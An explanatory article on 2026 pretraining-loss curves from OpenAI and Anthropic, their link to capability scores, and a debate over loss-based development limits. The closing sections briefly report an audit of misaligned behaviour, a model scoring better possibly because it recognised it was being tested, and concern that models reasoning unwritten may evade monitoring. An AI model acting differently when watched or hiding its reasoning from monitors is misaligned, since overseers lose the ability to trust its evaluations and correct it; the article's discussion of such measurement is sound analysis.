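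OpenAI switched to the o200k tokenizer in 2024, so that switch can't have caused a fall in loss in 2026. A later switch to shorter tokens could have caused it, but the tokens would have to be about 13% shorter to explain the whole difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Failing to correct for the tokenizer is therefore more likely to have hidden progress during the flat years than to have created the recent acceleration.

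### No matching break in capability scores

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor MCI, METR's own index, changed trend when OpenAI's loss suddenly began to fall faster. If lower loss makes a model more capable, the change should have shown up in these general measures of capability.

Anthropic's AECI scores for OpenAI's models rose faster while the loss was nearly flat than while it was falling. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months, or about 24 points a year, and the loss hardly changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27 points in 19 months, from 149 to 176.4, or about 17 points a year, and the loss fell by 0.14 nats.

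On 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They think models differ in how well they predict each token and how effectively they use long outputs to work towards an answer. Loss measures only the first ability, while benchmark scores depend on both, since the tests behind ECI and MCI let a model write as much as it needs. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models, so capability could have kept rising fairly steadily, first through better use of long outputs and later through better prediction.

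The explanation fits the history of the reasoning models, which improved so much with no change in loss. Another OpenAI finding, mentioned in Kaplan's post, also supports it. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. A good test would be to score models only on such tasks. If the explanation is right, that score should show the 2026 break much more clearly than ECI does.

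But the account is tentative. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports and doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view. The account also implies that OpenAI's gains from longer outputs slowed in 2026, at about the time its base models began improving faster, which would be quite a coincidence. A simpler possibility is that nine months of scattered benchmark scores are too little data to reveal a change in slope.

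### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models, from Claude 1 to three then unreleased models. These are some of the figures, as listed by 机器之心. Internal models appear under the month Anthropic gives for them. 机器之心 places Fable 5.2's release in September, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates it to 9 November.

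| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
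| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two companies' test data and units differ. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token.

Percentage changes are easier to compare because they don't depend on the units of loss. Before 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year and Anthropic's by about 6%. After the break in OpenAI's curve, its loss fell at a rate of about 19% a year. Anthropic's fell at a rate of about 9% a year over the seven months from Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in November, or about 18% if the series ends with the November internal model instead. The comparison is still rough because the two test sets have different irreducible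 losses.

In an update to their post, Cotra and Denain reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This difference supports gw's view that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining and was catching up. That view doesn't explain why Anthropic, which had no such pause, may have sped up too.

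Lower loss and higher scores mostly went together at Anthropic in 2026, with some exceptions. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss as the August model but scored 3.6 points higher. These differences are small beside the 16-point rise from Fable 5 to the November model, so loss was a good guide to the direction of progress over the year, though it predicted the order of neighbouring models poorly.

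Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 176.4 may be too low relative to Fable 5.2's 179.4.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. That threshold is less than five times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have contributed so much that pretraining loss is now a much better indicator of capability than training compute. Compute still matters for experiments, synthetic training text and reinforcement learning, but a forecast based on the size of the final training run would have badly underestimated these models.

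### Loss as a basis for limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He favours loss because it summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It could also give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

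Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has three objections to using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which is the most important point for forecasting. A limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's chart would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on AECI. Kaplan says loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, but a higher loss is weak evidence that it is safe to ignore. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models also applied to closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress.

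Kaplan's second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence them. Developers could raise a model's measured loss without making the finished product worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ more from that of the training text. More crudely, they could multiply every probability by 0.95 and give the remainder to meaningless tokens. This would add 0.05 nats to the loss, a third of the loss difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, usually without changing the model's most likely token.

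Customers don't pay for low loss, so such changes would cost a developer almost nothing. To lower its ECI score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Davidmanheim partly disagrees, because he thinks a base model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, though he accepts that a developer could trivially sabotage it.

The different tokenizers are an easier problem. Davidmanheim warned that a limit on loss per token, if not adjusted for the tokenizer, would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. Measuring loss in bits per byte would correct for the tokenizers, but the companies would still have to agree on a shared test text and keep it out of their training data.

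Kaplan's last objection is that a cap could make AI development less safe. Developers would have a reason to take smaller base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. He supports this with results from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. The audit scores misaligned behaviour, and lower is better:

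| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The stronger base models did better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Stronger base models could also be harder to monitor, because they may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch.

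He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside evaluators inside the companies to check these figures on unreleased models. Both companies' data support using more than one measure. A limit on loss alone would have missed OpenAI's reasoning models, and many of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the 10^26 operations that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define a frontier model.

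### Did anyone predict which ability would appear at which loss?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI risk, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on its vertical axis. No published forecast contradicts him. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately, and its pass rates on most groups of programming problems, but it made no public forecast that a model would produce new mathematics at a loss of 0.76. Outsiders could not have made one, because they didn't know the losses or the test text until November 2026.

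Predictions of this kind are possible on a small scale. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models to look for early signs of an ability, and predicted the loss at which OpenLLaMA would rise above chance on four benchmarks, each time to within 0.1 nats. But they already had the benchmarks, so they knew what to look for. Their margin of error would also be too wide for OpenAI's purposes. On OpenAI's loss scale, 0.1 nats is two thirds of the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra and more than the distance from GPT-6.2 Astra to the bottom of Pachocki's range, though the comparison is approximate because the scales differ.

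Pachocki's forecast is hard to check because he gives a narrow range of losses but no particular ability, and "transformative" has no agreed test. Any remarkable achievement by a model with a loss of 0.69 would seem to confirm the forecast, though OpenAI's post-training may be responsible for much of it. The forecast would be easier to check if, before OpenAI trains the next model, he named a task that models with a loss of 0.73 can't do and specified the post-training and thinking time he assumes.
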